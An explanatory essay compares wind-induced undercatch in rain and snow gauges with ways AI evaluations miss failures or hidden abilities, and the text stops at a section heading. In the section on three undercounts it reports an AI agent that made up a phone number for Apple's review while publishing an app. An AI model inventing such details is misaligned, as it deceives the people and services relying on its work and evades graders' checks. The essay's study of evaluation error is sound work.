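# Correcting rain and snow gauges for undercatch, and AI evaluations for what they miss

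## What gauges and AI evaluations fail to count

A precipitation gauge is an open container that collects rain or snow to measure how much fell. Most gauges collect less than reaches the ground, mainly because wind carries some drops and flakes past the opening. Meteorologists call the missing part undercatch, and they correct for it by working out how the loss depends on the weather. An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or how often it goes wrong. It can miss a failure by scoring it as a success or by never triggering it, and a weak set-up can hide an ability that the system has. Whether evaluators can make corrections like the meteorologists' depends first on how each kind of measurement produces a number.

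### From collected water to a depth

The usual gauge is an upright cylinder, often with a funnel that leads into a storage container. Meteorologists report its catch in millimetres, as the depth the water would reach on level ground if none of it ran off or soaked in. One millimetre equals one litre per square metre. To find the depth, the observer divides the collected volume by the area of the gauge's opening. *Calibration of Precipitation Instruments*, a set of training slides by Doerschel and Dag, uses the example of a gauge with an opening of 200 square centimetres, where 20 millilitres of water make 1 mm and 160 millilitres make 8 mm. Observers record snow as the water it contains, so they melt or weigh it, while automatic gauges heat the funnel or hold antifreeze.

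The division is simple, but the 160 millilitres is uncertain. The 2018 text of *Measurement of Precipitation*, a chapter of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) guide to instruments, gives typical sizes for the losses. Water that clings to the inside of the collector and the container accounts for 2% to 15% in summer and 1% to 8% in winter. Evaporation takes up to 4%, and splashing moves another 1% to 2% in or out. Wind usually causes a larger loss than any of these, according to *Tipping-bucket rain gauges*, a review by Dunn, Fowler and colleagues (2025). WMO (2025) has since announced a major update to its chapter.

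WMO calls all of these catching errors, meaning that the container does not hold the water that should be in it. A quantification error comes afterwards, when the instrument mismeasures the water it does hold. Quantification errors are easier to correct because a technician can find them in a laboratory by running water through the gauge at a known rate and comparing the reading. Catching errors can't be found this way because nobody can make a known amount of snow fall over a gauge in a field.

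### Errors that average out and errors that do not

An observer who reads the scale a little high one day and a little low the next makes a random error. Random error varies unpredictably between measurements, and its average is generally taken to be zero, according to the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), whose guidance laboratories use worldwide. JCGM defines systematic error as error that stays constant or varies predictably. Undercatch is systematic. The loss changes with the wind from storm to storm, but later windy days do not add extra water to the gauge to offset earlier losses.

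Taking more readings reduces random error but not systematic bias. If single readings scatter with a standard deviation *s*, the mean of *n* independent readings scatters with *s*/√*n*. Suppose that 10 mm truly falls on each of 100 days, that the gauge catches four fifths of it every time, and that readings scatter by 0.2 mm. The average of the 100 readings will lie within a few hundredths of a millimetre of 8 mm, which is very precise but 2 mm too low. Because repetition leaves systematic bias in place, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a 2026 paper on automating research, recommends measuring again with a different instrument or a different physical principle.

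The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *systematic error* describes errors that share a cause and a sign and are therefore correctable in principle. The JCGM (2008) guide to measurement uncertainty adds that somebody must first have recognised the effect. An unrecognised effect still makes the result wrong but cannot be included in the stated uncertainty, so a badly biased figure can have a reassuringly small error bar.

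For a gauge, the correction starts from catch efficiency (CE), the amount the gauge collects divided by the amount that a reference gauge, the best measurement available, collects over the same period. Then

true amount = reading / catch efficiency.

If the ordinary gauge collects 8 mm while the reference gauge collects 10 mm, the ordinary gauge's catch efficiency is 0.8. If it then collects 12 mm in a later storm with similar wind and temperature, with no reference gauge nearby, the estimated precipitation is 12 / 0.8 = 15 mm. WMO instead multiplies the measured amount by a factor *k*, the correct amount divided by the measured one, which is 1.25 here.

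Dividing by the catch efficiency enlarges the random scatter along with the signal, so at an efficiency of 0.8 a reading error of 0.2 mm becomes 0.25 mm. It also adds error when the efficiency is wrong for the occasion. If the gauge caught everything on a calm day, dividing a correct reading of 8 mm by 0.8 would give 10 mm, which is 2 mm too high. WMO warns that adjustments can increase the error, and it strongly recommends publishing the measured value next to the adjusted one. Dunn and colleagues judge that existing correction methods are still not robust enough for wide adoption, so gauge correction is a worked example with known weaknesses rather than a finished method.

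### Benchmarks, graders and elicitation

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, defines an evaluation as giving an AI system an input and applying a rule to the output to judge how well the system did. A benchmark is a fixed collection of such tasks, with a common scoring method, that evaluators can run on many systems. Its result is usually a pass rate, the share of tasks that the system completed. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of problems that users reported in popular Python software. The system has to write a repair, which passes if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that worked.

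The grader is whatever marks an output as a success or a failure. In SWE-bench Verified it is test code, and elsewhere it may be an answer key, a person or another AI model. Anthropic compares code, model and human graders. Code graders are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they tend to reject valid answers in an unexpected form. Models can judge free-form writing, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need checking against human judgments. Human experts set the standard for the other graders, but they are slow and expensive.

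Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and training that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. A model allowed to run its own code and try again after an error will often solve tasks that it fails with a single attempt and no tools. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises outside evaluators on elicitation in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It warns that default settings may hide an ability, and that evaluators who tune their set-up too closely to the test will get a score that does not carry over to other tasks.

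AI evaluations have both random and systematic errors. A model's outputs differ between runs, so evaluators run each task several times, and the variation averages out, as a gauge observer's random reading errors do. But a grader that accepts a certain kind of wrong answer will accept it on every run, so averaging does not remove that error.

The two fields have had little contact. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticises AI evaluation for making little use of metrology, the science of measurement, and calls for a general theory to fill the gap. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes metrology as new to AI risk assessment, where current methods generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. There seems to be no published comparison of gauge undercatch with AI evaluation. The comparison here draws on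 two separate literatures, and each parallel needs its own justification.

### Three undercounts

Graders mark some failures that happen during a test as successes. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps) to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent did so with one avoidable human intervention, but the researchers found in its logs that it had made up a phone number for Apple's review process. A grader that checked only whether the app had appeared in the store would have recorded a success.

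This undercount resembles a quantification error more than undercatch proper, because the failure is present in the output but the grader misses it. A more careful judge can therefore grade the same output again. Graders also fail good work, a complication that wind does not introduce. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the test marked it as a failure. Any correction therefore needs two rates: the share of true failures that the grader catches and the share of true successes that it wrongly fails.

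Other failures never happen during the test because nothing in it triggers them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a closed test environment can only approximate the vague instructions and unpredictable surroundings of real tasks. A lopsided set of tasks also misses failures. If every task checks that an agent searches the web when it should, an agent that searches before answering anything gets full marks. Leaked questions can hide failures too, since a system that was trained on the test items may answer them correctly and still fail on new ones. Rare failures may not appear in a small test. If a system goes wrong once in 10,000 uses, a test of 500 independent, representative tasks has about a 95% chance of showing no such failure.

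This case resembles undercatch more closely, but the simple correction is less useful. The test didn't capture the failures, so there is no output to regrade. Dividing by a catch efficiency doesn't help either when the test has recorded no failures, because the result is still zero. A gauge in a strong wind, by contrast, normally collects some rain or snow, which provides information about the amount it missed.

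In the remaining case, the evaluation misses an ability, because the system fails a task that it could have done with a better prompt, more time or the right tools. Kapoor and colleagues list trivial obstacles that can stop a capable agent, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors) or a limit on how many requests a website accepts. Lack of money can also hide an ability. Their app experiment cost about $1,000, and one in which Anthropic had agents write a C compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions, cost about $20,000. Nobody can spend that much on each of several hundred benchmark tasks, so benchmarks run on smaller budgets and show less of what the systems can do. Even a score of zero is weak evidence of inability. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails all of a hundred attempts at a task, the most likely explanation is that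 the task is broken.

A hidden ability is easy to confuse with a grader's false alarm, because both lower the score. In a false alarm, the grader marked a correct output wrong. Regrading can fix that, but it won't change the score when an ability is hidden, because the output really was a failure.

The first two undercounts make a system look better than it is, and the undercount of ability makes it look less capable. One score can contain all three. Suppose a system passes 70 of 100 tasks, but careful re-marking shows that 10 of those passes were failures, and better tools would have let it complete another 15. The system then completed 60 tasks in the test and could have completed 75. The published 70 is well above the 60, and is fairly close to the 75 only because the two errors partly cancel. Somebody deciding whether to rely on the system for routine work needs the 60, along with some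 idea of the failures that the test never provoked. Somebody asking whether it could carry out a dangerous task should use the 75.

### Correcting without the true amount

All these corrections have the same problem. Catch efficiency is defined as a fraction of the true amount, and nobody observes the true amount. ISO's *Hydrometry — Catching-type liquid precipitation measuring gauges* (2021) acknowledges that rain gauges have no absolute physical standard to compare them with. JCGM goes further and says the true value of any measured quantity cannot be known. Meteorologists therefore treat the reading from a better-sheltered gauge as the true amount, although that gauge has errors of its own.

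AI evaluators have substitutes for a true reference, but their quality varies widely. Evaluators can use a more trusted judge to find failures that the grader misses, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks them to check automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. Experts make mistakes too, and a correction fitted to their verdicts will reproduce their mistakes. For failures that the test never triggers, the nearest thing to a reference is the record of real use, which arrives after the harm and contains only what somebody noticed. For hidden abilities, evaluators have the best set-up found so far. Success with that set-up proves that the model can do the task, but if the model fails, a set-up that nobody has tried might still have worked.

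## Why wind makes gauges read low

Anyone who corrects a gauge reading assumes that the loss in one storm helps predict the loss in another. This assumption is reasonable for wind because the loss has a known physical cause, which observers began to work out in the nineteenth century.

### From Heberden to Jevons

In *Of the Different Quantities of Rain, Which Appear to Fall* (1769), the physician William Heberden compared two well-made gauges about a mile apart in London. One collected less than the other almost every time it rained. It stood above the neighbouring chimneys and the other stood well below them, so Heberden suspected that height was responsible. He put one funnel above the chimneys of a house and another in its garden, and found the same difference. He then added a gauge on the roof of Westminster Abbey. Over the year from July 1766, the gauge below the roofline collected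 22.6 inches, the one on top of the house 18.1 inches and the one on the Abbey 12.1 inches.

Heberden had guarded against evaporation by leading the water through a long tube into a corked bottle. He could not explain the result, and guessed that some unknown property of electricity played a part. Almost a century later, *On a Difficulty in the Theory of Rain* still treated it as a paradox. Yet in 1819 a writer named Meikle had already suggested that the gauge was responsible, because it obstructs the wind and makes the air rush faster and slightly upwards over its mouth. In 1861 W. S. Jevons also blamed the gauge, arguing that it disturbs the air flowing past it, and that this air carries away some of the rain the gauge would otherwise catch. According to the Glossary of Meteorology's *Jevons effect* entry, the size of the loss depends on wind speed and the gauge's height above the ground.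 Wind generally strengthens with height, which explains the order of Heberden's three totals.

### How air carries precipitation past the opening

Wind cannot pass through a gauge, so it goes round the sides and over the top. The air going over the top speeds up, and near the upwind rim it also rises. Rain or snow about to fall into the opening enters this air first. The rising air slows its fall and the faster flow pushes it further downwind, so some of it clears the far rim and lands behind the gauge.

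The effect is larger for particles that fall more slowly. Suppose the opening is 16 cm across and the wind blows at 5 metres per second (m/s), so a particle moving with the wind crosses the opening in 0.032 seconds. In that time a snowflake falling at 1 m/s sinks 3.2 cm, and a raindrop falling at 5 m/s sinks 16 cm. If the air over the opening rises at 0.5 m/s, the snowflake sinks only 1.6 cm, so half of the flakes that would have gone in now miss. The raindrop still sinks 14.4 cm, a tenth less than before. The actual loss of rain is smaller than this, because a heavy drop has too much inertia to take on the air's motion in a few hundredths of a second.

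Cauteruccio, Brambilla and colleagues (2021) filmed this effect in *Wind Tunnel Validation of a Particle Tracking Model*. They released water drops about a millimetre across upwind of two full-size gauges, in winds of roughly 9 to 14 m/s, and recorded 188 paths. The paths bent after the drops passed the upwind rim, and a few drops heading for the far side of the opening overshot it. The effect was easier to see than in natural rain because the drops started from rest and had not reached their full fall speed. At full speed, the paths of drops this size would not have bent perceptibly.

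Wind reduces a gauge's catch of snow more than its catch of rain, mainly because snow falls more slowly. *Unshielded precipitation gauge collection efficiency with wind speed and hydrometeor fall velocity* (Hoover, Earle and colleagues, 2021) reports average fall speeds of 0.9 to 2.3 m/s during snow and 1.4 to 6.4 m/s during rain, measured at a test site in Ontario. The ranges overlap because drizzle falls about as fast as wet snow.

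Light rain is also harder to catch than heavy rain because its drops are smaller. Muchan and Dixon (2019), in *Insights into rainfall undercatch for differing raingauge rim heights*, looked closely at four rain events at Wallingford in southern England. A gauge with its rim 1 m above the ground missed 25% to 30% of the rain in the two light events, but only 5% to 8% in the two heavy ones. Across all 282 events in the study, the link between intensity and loss was weak, and the site had too few heavy storms to test it well.

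### How much gauges lose

The largest losses occur in winter. *Analysis of single-Alter-shielded and unshielded measurements of mixed and solid precipitation* (2017) gives averages from the World Meteorological Organization's Solid Precipitation Intercomparison Experiment (WMO-SPICE), whose main measurements cover the winters of 2013–2015. Across eight sites, unshielded gauges missed 34% of the precipitation, or 0.50 mm per hour. Gauges inside a single Alter shield, a ring of slats that slows the wind around the opening, missed 24%, or 0.35 mm per hour, so the shield removed less than a third of the loss. These averages include calm periods. Hoover and colleagues note that an unshielded gauge can catch less than half of the snow once the wind exceeds 5 m/s.

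Shields do not work better partly because they are obstacles too. *The collection efficiency of shielded and unshielded precipitation gauges. Part I* (Colli, Lanza and colleagues, 2016) attributes the bending of snowflake paths to the shield as well as the gauge. Shields help very little with rain. *Comparative rainfall observations from pit and aboveground rain gauges* (Duchon and Essenberg, 2001) covers 101 rain events near an airport in Oklahoma, where unshielded gauges lost 4% to 5% of the rain. An Alter shield cut the loss by less than 1%.

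Rain losses can still be large where the wind is strong. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Wind-Induced Undercatch in Rainfall Measurements*, Pollock, O'Donnell and colleagues (2018) compared gauges at a lowland farm in north-east England and at an upland site in south-west Scotland, where the average wind is about twice as strong. Their reference gauge sat in a pit with its opening at ground level, where it hardly obstructs the wind. An ordinary cylindrical gauge with its rim at 0.5 m missed an average of 9.4% of the rain at the lowland site and 23.8% at the upland one. In the worst single event it missed 38.5%.

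Pollock and colleagues also tested aerodynamically shaped gauges and put one of them at two heights. Muchan and Dixon varied only the height, comparing each of their gauges with a pit gauge of the same make.

| Site | Gauge | Rim height | Mean rain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowland (Pollock and colleagues) | Cylindrical | 0.5 m | 9.4% |
| Lowland (Pollock and colleagues) | Aerodynamic | 0.5 m | 3.4% |
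| Upland (Pollock and colleagues) | Cylindrical | 0.5 m | 23.8% |
| Upland (Pollock and colleagues) | Aerodynamic | 0.5 m | 11.2% |
| Upland (Pollock and colleagues) | Aerodynamic | 1.5 m | 17.5% |
| Wallingford (Muchan and Dixon) | Weighing | 0.3 m | 6.3% |
| Wallingford (Muchan and Dixon) | Weighing | 1.0 m | 12.7% |

A better shape cut the loss by roughly half or more, and raising the same gauge by a metre or less increased it considerably. The shapes are harder to compare than the heights because the pit gauges at both of Pollock and colleagues' sites were aerodynamic models, so the figures for the cylinder may include differences between makes that calibration did not remove. The smallest figure, 3.4%, is statistically distinguishable from zero, but it corresponds to only 0.39 mm per event, not much more than the average difference of 0.24 mm between two identical gauges in the same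 pit.

### How closely the loss follows the wind

If wind causes the loss, catch efficiency should be lower in windier periods. Pollock and colleagues at first found no obvious relationship. Their rain events lasted from one hour to three days, and averaging over a long event hides most of the changes in the wind. They then split the ten largest events at each site into intervals of one or two hours, but the data points still scattered widely.

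The relationship between wind speed and catch efficiency was clear only in the three largest upland storms, once intervals with less than 2.5 mm of rain were excluded. Over two-hour intervals in this subset, wind speed explained 81% of the variance in the aerodynamic gauge's catch efficiency, and the fitted line gave a loss of 16.7% in a 6 m/s wind. Over one-hour intervals, wind speed explained 58%. The two-hour figure was 51% for the same type of gauge mounted at 1.5 m and 10% for the cylinder, the most common shape worldwide.

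Some of this scatter comes from the instruments. All the gauges had tipping buckets, which empty and register a count after every 0.2 mm of rain. In an interval with 1 mm of rain the bucket tips five times, so one extra or missing tip changes the catch efficiency by 0.2, more than most of the wind losses. The cylinder also had a different bucket from the pit gauge, so the two tipped at different moments. Pollock and colleagues suggest that the cylinder's blunt shape also adds turbulence that an average wind speed does not capture.

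The 81% figure is a best case, from three storms selected for their size. At Wallingford, Muchan and Dixon found that loss rose with wind speed, but the relationship was weak, though very unlikely to be due to chance. Wind clearly drives the average loss of rain, but it is a much poorer guide to how much a particular gauge missed in a particular hour.

### What airflow simulations add

Field data cannot separate the influences on catch very well, because a windy day may also be colder or bring smaller drops. A computer simulation can change one of them and hold the rest fixed. It first calculates the speed and direction of the air at millions of points around a digital model of the gauge. It then releases particles upwind and moves each one forward in short steps. At every step two forces act on the particle: its weight, and the drag of the air, which is

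drag = ½ × *C* × *ρ* × *A* × *u*².

Here *ρ* is the density of the air, *A* is the particle's cross-section, *u* is its speed relative to the air around it, and *C* is a drag coefficient taken from experiments. The program then counts the particles that land in the opening and divides that count by the number that would have landed there if the gauge had not disturbed the air.

That last number is the true amount, which nobody can observe in the field. It is true only within the model, so the model has to be tested separately. Cauteruccio and colleagues compared simulated airflow with wind-tunnel measurements and found close agreement except just above the opening of one gauge, where turbulence is strongest. The simulated drop paths also matched the filmed ones, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers couldn't measure each drop's diameter accurately enough and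 chose the value that made the simulated path fit.

Hoover and colleagues simulated a common weighing gauge without a shield, in winds of up to 10 m/s. They released raindrops, ice pellets, wet snow and dry snow with fall speeds between 0.25 and 10 m/s. Particles with the same fall speed had similar catch efficiencies even when their size, density and mass were very different. The difference between types was typically 0.05, and 0.18 at most. At a fall speed of 1 m/s, the catch of rain and dry snow dropped by about the same amount as the wind rose, and at a fall speed of 5 m/s the gauge caught nearly everything. The type of precipitation therefore matters mainly because it determines how fast the particles fall.

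### Adding fall speed to the correction

Hoover and colleagues then tested the idea outdoors, using two winters of measurements from the Ontario site. An unshielded gauge stood near an identical reference gauge inside a double wooden fence. A small upward-pointing radar measured the particles' fall speed from the frequency shift of the reflected signal. The researchers compared the two gauges over half-hour periods in which the reference collected at least 0.25 mm.

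In snow, the unshielded gauge's catch efficiency fell almost linearly as the wind rose, to about 0.3 at 5 m/s, while in rain it stayed close to 1. Most existing corrections use air temperature to tell rain from snow, but between −5 and 2 °C the site had rain, snow and mixtures of both, with average fall speeds from 1 to 6 m/s. When the researchers grouped the periods by fall speed instead, the pattern was much clearer. The gauge caught nearly everything at fall speeds above 2.5 m/s, but below 1.5 m/s it caught steadily less as the wind rose.

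A correction based on wind and temperature, fitted to this site's own data, left a typical error of 0.12 in catch efficiency (the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight). Using fall speed instead of temperature reduced the error by a third, to 0.08. The table gives the same kind of error for the half-hourly amounts, in millimetres.

| Correction | All periods | Rain | Mixed | Snow |
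|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Wind and temperature, fitted at eight sites | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Wind and temperature, fitted at this site | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Wind and fall speed, from the simulation | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.07 | about 0.10 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from rain and mixed precipitation. The corrections based on temperature treated some cold rain as snow and added water that the gauge had never lost, which made the rain readings less accurate than uncorrected ones. Measuring fall speed helped here mainly by showing when a reading needed no correction. For snow alone, corrections based on temperature worked about as well as those based on fall speed.

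Of the three corrections in the table, the one from the simulation is the most persuasive because its formula did not come from the field data, although the researchers did choose the method of averaging fall speed, out of two, that gave the smaller error. They also fitted two corrections based on wind and fall speed directly to the measurements. These had errors of 0.09 and 0.07 mm, but they had the advantage of being tested on the same data used to fit them. All the results come from one site, which had no snow in winds above 6 m/s, where losses are greatest.

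### What a weather station can measure

Gauge correction works because an anemometer can measure the wind that causes the loss, regardless of how much snow the gauge catches. The mechanics of air and falling particles are the same everywhere, so a gauge of a given shape and height should lose about the same share of rain or snow whenever the wind and fall speed are the same. Meteorologists can therefore measure the loss at a few well-equipped sites and predict it at stations that have no reference gauge. To use the same method, an AI evaluator would need a quantity that predicts the share of failures missed and that the evaluator can record without first finding those failures.

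Cauteruccio and Lanza (2020), in *Parameterization of the Collection Efficiency of a Cylindrical Catching-Type Rain Gauge*, point out that weather stations commonly measure wind already, so using wind data adds no significant cost. Measuring fall speed requires another instrument. Canada has used upward-facing radar at automatic stations, and other countries have sensors that can also measure it, but Hoover and colleagues caution that nobody has established how accurate these are across different winds and types of precipitation.

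Weather services still rarely correct their rain records for wind. Cauteruccio and Lanza attribute this to the number of influences involved and the inconsistent results of field experiments. *Correcting Precipitation Undercatch Caused by the Wind* (Dutton and Balsamo, 2025) proposes better instruments and machine learning. Dunn and colleagues find that improved gauge design and installation have already reduced undercatch, but think researchers need to do more to make users aware of it. Pollock and colleagues consider an aerodynamic gauge the simplest and cheapest improvement, though few national weather services have adopted one.

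Changing equipment can also increase the loss. Since 2013 many British stations have switched from tipping-bucket gauges, with rims at about 0.3 m, to weighing gauges with rims at 1 m. At Wallingford the older setup caught 94.4% of the rain and the newer one 87.3%. A station that made the switch there would record 7% to 8% less rain even if the weather had not changed.

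## Choosing a reference when the true amount is unknown

If the reference gauge also reads low, an ordinary gauge's real loss is larger than its measured loss, and the corrected amount is still too small. Since nobody can check the reference against the true amount, meteorologists need other reasons to trust it. They have good reasons for rain but weaker ones for snow. WMO's *Report on the Field Reference System for precipitation amount* notes that no measurement standard exists for snow.

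### A gauge in a pit

The reference for rain is the pit gauge, which has its body out of the wind and its rim level with the ground. Vuerich, Monesi and colleagues (2010) add in *The WMO Field Intercomparison of Rainfall Intensity (RI) Gauges* that air moves most slowly at the level of the gauge's opening, and that turbulence's vertical motion dies out at the ground.

Rain would splash into the gauge from the edges of a bare pit, so WMO specifies a surrounding grating about 1.9 m square and 12 cm deep, with bars about 12 cm apart. Rain falls through the gaps and drains away, and the solid ground is at least 60 cm from the central opening.

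Vuerich and colleagues put four gauges in pits at Vigna di Valle in Italy and installed the same four models in the open, 1 m above the ground, so that differences between models could not be mistaken for wind loss. A laboratory had already calibrated the gauges with a water flow known to within 0.45%. The calibration dealt with quantification errors and the pits prevented most of the wind loss, so a large error in the reference is unlikely.

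A pit gauge does not work for snow. Wind blows loose snow along the ground into the pit, so the gauge collects snow that fell elsewhere and reads too high. Once the snow is deep enough, it buries the opening. *A new reference-quality precipitation gauge wind shield* (Kochendorfer, Meyers and colleagues, 2023) rules out pit gauges wherever it snows.

### Trimmed bushes and double fences

A reference gauge for snow has to stand above the snow cover but out of the wind. At Valdai, a hydrological research station in Russia, observers placed a gauge among bushes and trimmed them to the height of its rim. Most of the wind passes over the tops of the bushes as if they were raised ground, so the gauge does not stick out into it. WMO ranks dense vegetation at rim height above fences, and fences above ordinary windshields. The bush gauge was the primary reference in WMO's snow comparison of the early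 1990s, according to *The quantification and correction of wind-induced precipitation measurement errors* (Kochendorfer, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2017).

Few sites can grow and maintain such bushes, so WMO also adopted a secondary reference that sites can build. The Double Fence Intercomparison Reference (DFIR) has two eight-sided wooden fences, one inside the other, 12 m and 4 m across. Their slats are 1.5 m long and reach about 3 m above the ground. Gaps make up half of each fence's surface, so the fences slow the wind without forcing all of it over the top. A Tretyakov gauge, a Russian manual gauge with its own small shield, stands in the centre.

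Observers usually read the manual gauge once or twice a day, which is not often enough to test automatic gauges that report at least once an hour. For WMO-SPICE, meteorologists put an automatic weighing gauge with a single Alter shield inside the same double fence and added a sensor that detects falling precipitation. They call this the Double Fence Automated Reference (DFAR).

Different gauges caught different amounts of snow, even inside identical fences. In *An Assessment of the Geonor T-200B Inside a Large Octagonal Double Fence*, Smith and Yang compared the automatic gauge with the DFIR in 43 snowfalls at Bratt's Lake, an exposed site on the Canadian prairie. The automatic gauge caught 82% of the DFIR amount, after they had raised the DFIR readings to correct for wind loss. At Jokioinen in Finland, where snow fell in lighter winds, it caught 90%.

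WMO ranks the bush gauge first as a reference, followed by the DFIR and the DFAR. Sites that cannot build the fences use two identical automatic gauges, one with an Alter shield and one without. The difference between their readings gives some indication of how strongly the wind affects the catch.

### The reference undercatches too

Yang, Metcalf and colleagues (1993), in *True Snowfall*, compared the DFIR with the bush gauge in the Valdai records from 1970 to 1990. The DFIR caught 94% as much rain as the bush gauge, 92% as much mixed precipitation and 90% as much snow, according to Smith, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *The Environment and Climate Change Canada solid precipitation intercomparison data*. The 1993 analysis also produced a formula for cold, dry snow:

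bush gauge catch, as a percentage of DFIR catch = 100 + 1.89*W* + 0.000654*W*³ + 0.0000654*W*⁵,

where *W* is the wind speed at gauge height in metres per second. In calm air the formula gives 100, so the gauges agree. The bush gauge catches about 6% more at 3 m/s, 12% more at 6 m/s and 15% more at 7 m/s.

Yang (2014), in *Double Fence Intercomparison Reference (DFIR) vs. Bush Gauge for "true" snowfall measurement*, analysed the Valdai record from 1991 to 2010. At winds of 6–7 m/s, the bush gauge caught 20–50% more snow than the DFIR over 12 hours. Yet Yang's new equations put the DFIR's snow loss 3–6% lower than the earlier work had. These findings conflict if both are averages, because the 1993 formula gives a difference of only 12–15% at those wind speeds. The 20–50% range therefore probably describes individual 12-hour periods with unusually large differences.

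To compare an ordinary gauge with the bush gauge, meteorologists can multiply the catch efficiencies:

gauge / bush gauge = (gauge / DFIR) × (DFIR / bush gauge).

Suppose a gauge catches 4 mm of snow while the DFIR catches 10 mm, a catch efficiency of 40%. If the bush gauge would have caught 1.2 to 1.5 times the DFIR amount, which is Yang's range, it would have collected 12 to 15 mm. The ordinary gauge then caught only 27% to 33% of the bush-gauge amount, and correcting its reading to the DFIR amount would still leave the estimate 2 to 5 mm short. Using the 1993 formula instead of Yang's range, the ordinary gauge caught about 35% of the bush-gauge amount.

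Results from a gauge tested against the DFAR need one more conversion. Smith and colleagues cite two comparisons in which the DFAR caught 92% and 93% of the uncorrected DFIR amount. Multiplying 0.93 by the DFIR's catch ratio of 0.90 for snow gives 0.84, so a gauge that catches half of the DFAR amount catches about 42% of the bush-gauge amount. This calculation assumes that ratios measured at different sites, in different winds, hold for the same snowfall, and that the bush gauge is the best of the three.

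### A reversal at Caribou Creek

For a long time, Valdai was the only place where anyone had compared a bush gauge with the double fence. Canadian researchers began a second comparison in 2013 at Caribou Creek, in the forest of Saskatchewan. They used a gauge among young jack pines 2 to 3 m tall and built a DFAR about 100 m away, in a clearing of 60 by 40 m. The top of the DFAR's gauge was 3.5 m above the ground, higher than the trees. Before the first full season ended, Smith and Yang (2014) predicted in *Assessing the Relative Catch Efficiencies of the WMO-SPICE Double Fence Automated Reference* that the DFAR would catch less snow than the bush gauge because it stood in stronger wind.

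The DFAR caught more than the bush gauge in all four winters from 2013 to 2017. Smith and colleagues report that the bush gauge collected 93%, 93%, 92% and 97% of the DFAR totals. In the first winter, it collected 259.0 mm, compared with 279.6 mm for the DFAR.

Wind loss should have been small at this site, where the average wind was only 2.6 m/s. At that speed, the formula that Smith and Yang fitted at Bratt's Lake puts the DFAR's catch at 97% of the bush-gauge amount. The bush gauge should therefore have caught about 3% more than the DFAR, but it caught 3% to 8% less.

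Random scatter is unlikely to explain the difference. In WMO's comparison of five identical gauges in rain, half-hour readings scattered by 13.8%, but averaging about 190 such periods reduces the scatter to 1% if the errors are independent. The difference at Caribou Creek also had the same sign every winter. The pines may have sheltered the gauge less well than the bushes at Valdai do, since Smith and colleagues describe the two as similar but not identical. The winter totals also include some rain, whereas the formula applies to dry snow.

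Data processing could matter as well. Water evaporates from a weighing gauge between snowfalls, and Smith and colleagues estimate that evaporation and other false signals can leave errors of up to 10% in a seasonal total after automatic filtering. An analyst then reduces the error by correcting the record, partly by judgement, but the error before this correction can be larger than the difference between the two gauges.

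Kochendorfer, Earle and colleagues (2022), in *How Well Are We Measuring Snow Post-SPICE?*, write that the Caribou Creek comparison helped to validate the DFAR. The two references agreed to within 8%, so this is reasonable as a claim about the size of the difference, but the result does not support ranking the bush gauge above the DFAR.

### When a higher reading is a better one

The main argument for that ranking is that wind deflection only reduces a gauge's catch. If two gauges stand in the same snowfall and wind deflection is the only error, the one that collects more must be closer to the true amount, even if nobody knows what that amount is. The argument fails if something adds to the catch.

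Blowing snow can make a gauge read too high. WMO lists the wind's effect on falling precipitation as a negative error, but says the error from blowing and drifting snow can have either sign. Suppose the bush gauge collects 12 mm and the DFIR 10 mm. If both gauges caught only falling snow, at least 12 mm fell. But if 3 mm of the bush gauge's catch blew in from the ground, the true amount could be 9 mm, and the DFIR would be closer, though still 1 mm too high.

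At Valdai, blowing snow occurred in a third of the snowfalls over 3 mm, mostly with wind from the south, where there is a small lake. Yang and colleagues removed those events in their 1993 analysis and found that the bush gauge still caught more than the DFIR. This is the best evidence for the bush gauge because it tests the most obvious alternative explanation, that blowing snow caused the difference. But it depends on whether the station recorded blowing snow correctly.

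Blowing snow can be difficult to exclude. Smith and Yang tried to exclude it at Bratt's Lake and still suspected that it had caused some of their errors. In two snowfalls, with winds of 6.8 and 8.0 m/s, the automatic gauge caught more than the corrected DFIR amount. Without those two points, wind speed explained 57% of the variance in catch efficiency instead of 36%. But discarding readings only because they are too high would build the assumption that gauges catch too little into the data.

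Raising the gauge keeps out some of the blowing snow. At Haukeliseter, a Norwegian mountain site where the snow is often 3 m deep, Kochendorfer and colleagues used gauges mounted at 4.5 m. But the wind is usually stronger at that height, so the gauges probably miss more of the falling snow.

The double fence may also increase the catch. Thériault, Rasmussen and colleagues (2014), in *Examination of the Catch Efficiency of the Double Fence Intercomparison Reference (DFIR)*, simulated the airflow around the fences and tracked different kinds of snowflake through it. They compared the results with snow crystals that a video instrument recorded inside a real DFIR. In the full study, *Impact of wind direction, wind speed, and particle characteristics* (Thériault, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2015), the snow reaching the centre sometimes exceeded the actual snowfall. The amount depended on the type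 of snowflake and the wind's speed and direction.

The 2015 simulations included only the fence, and a gauge in the centre would still deflect some of the snow that reached it. But they weaken the argument that the highest reading is the best. They also offer a possible explanation for Caribou Creek, where the fenced gauge may have gained snow or the bush gauge may have lost more than expected.

### Checks that do not need the true amount

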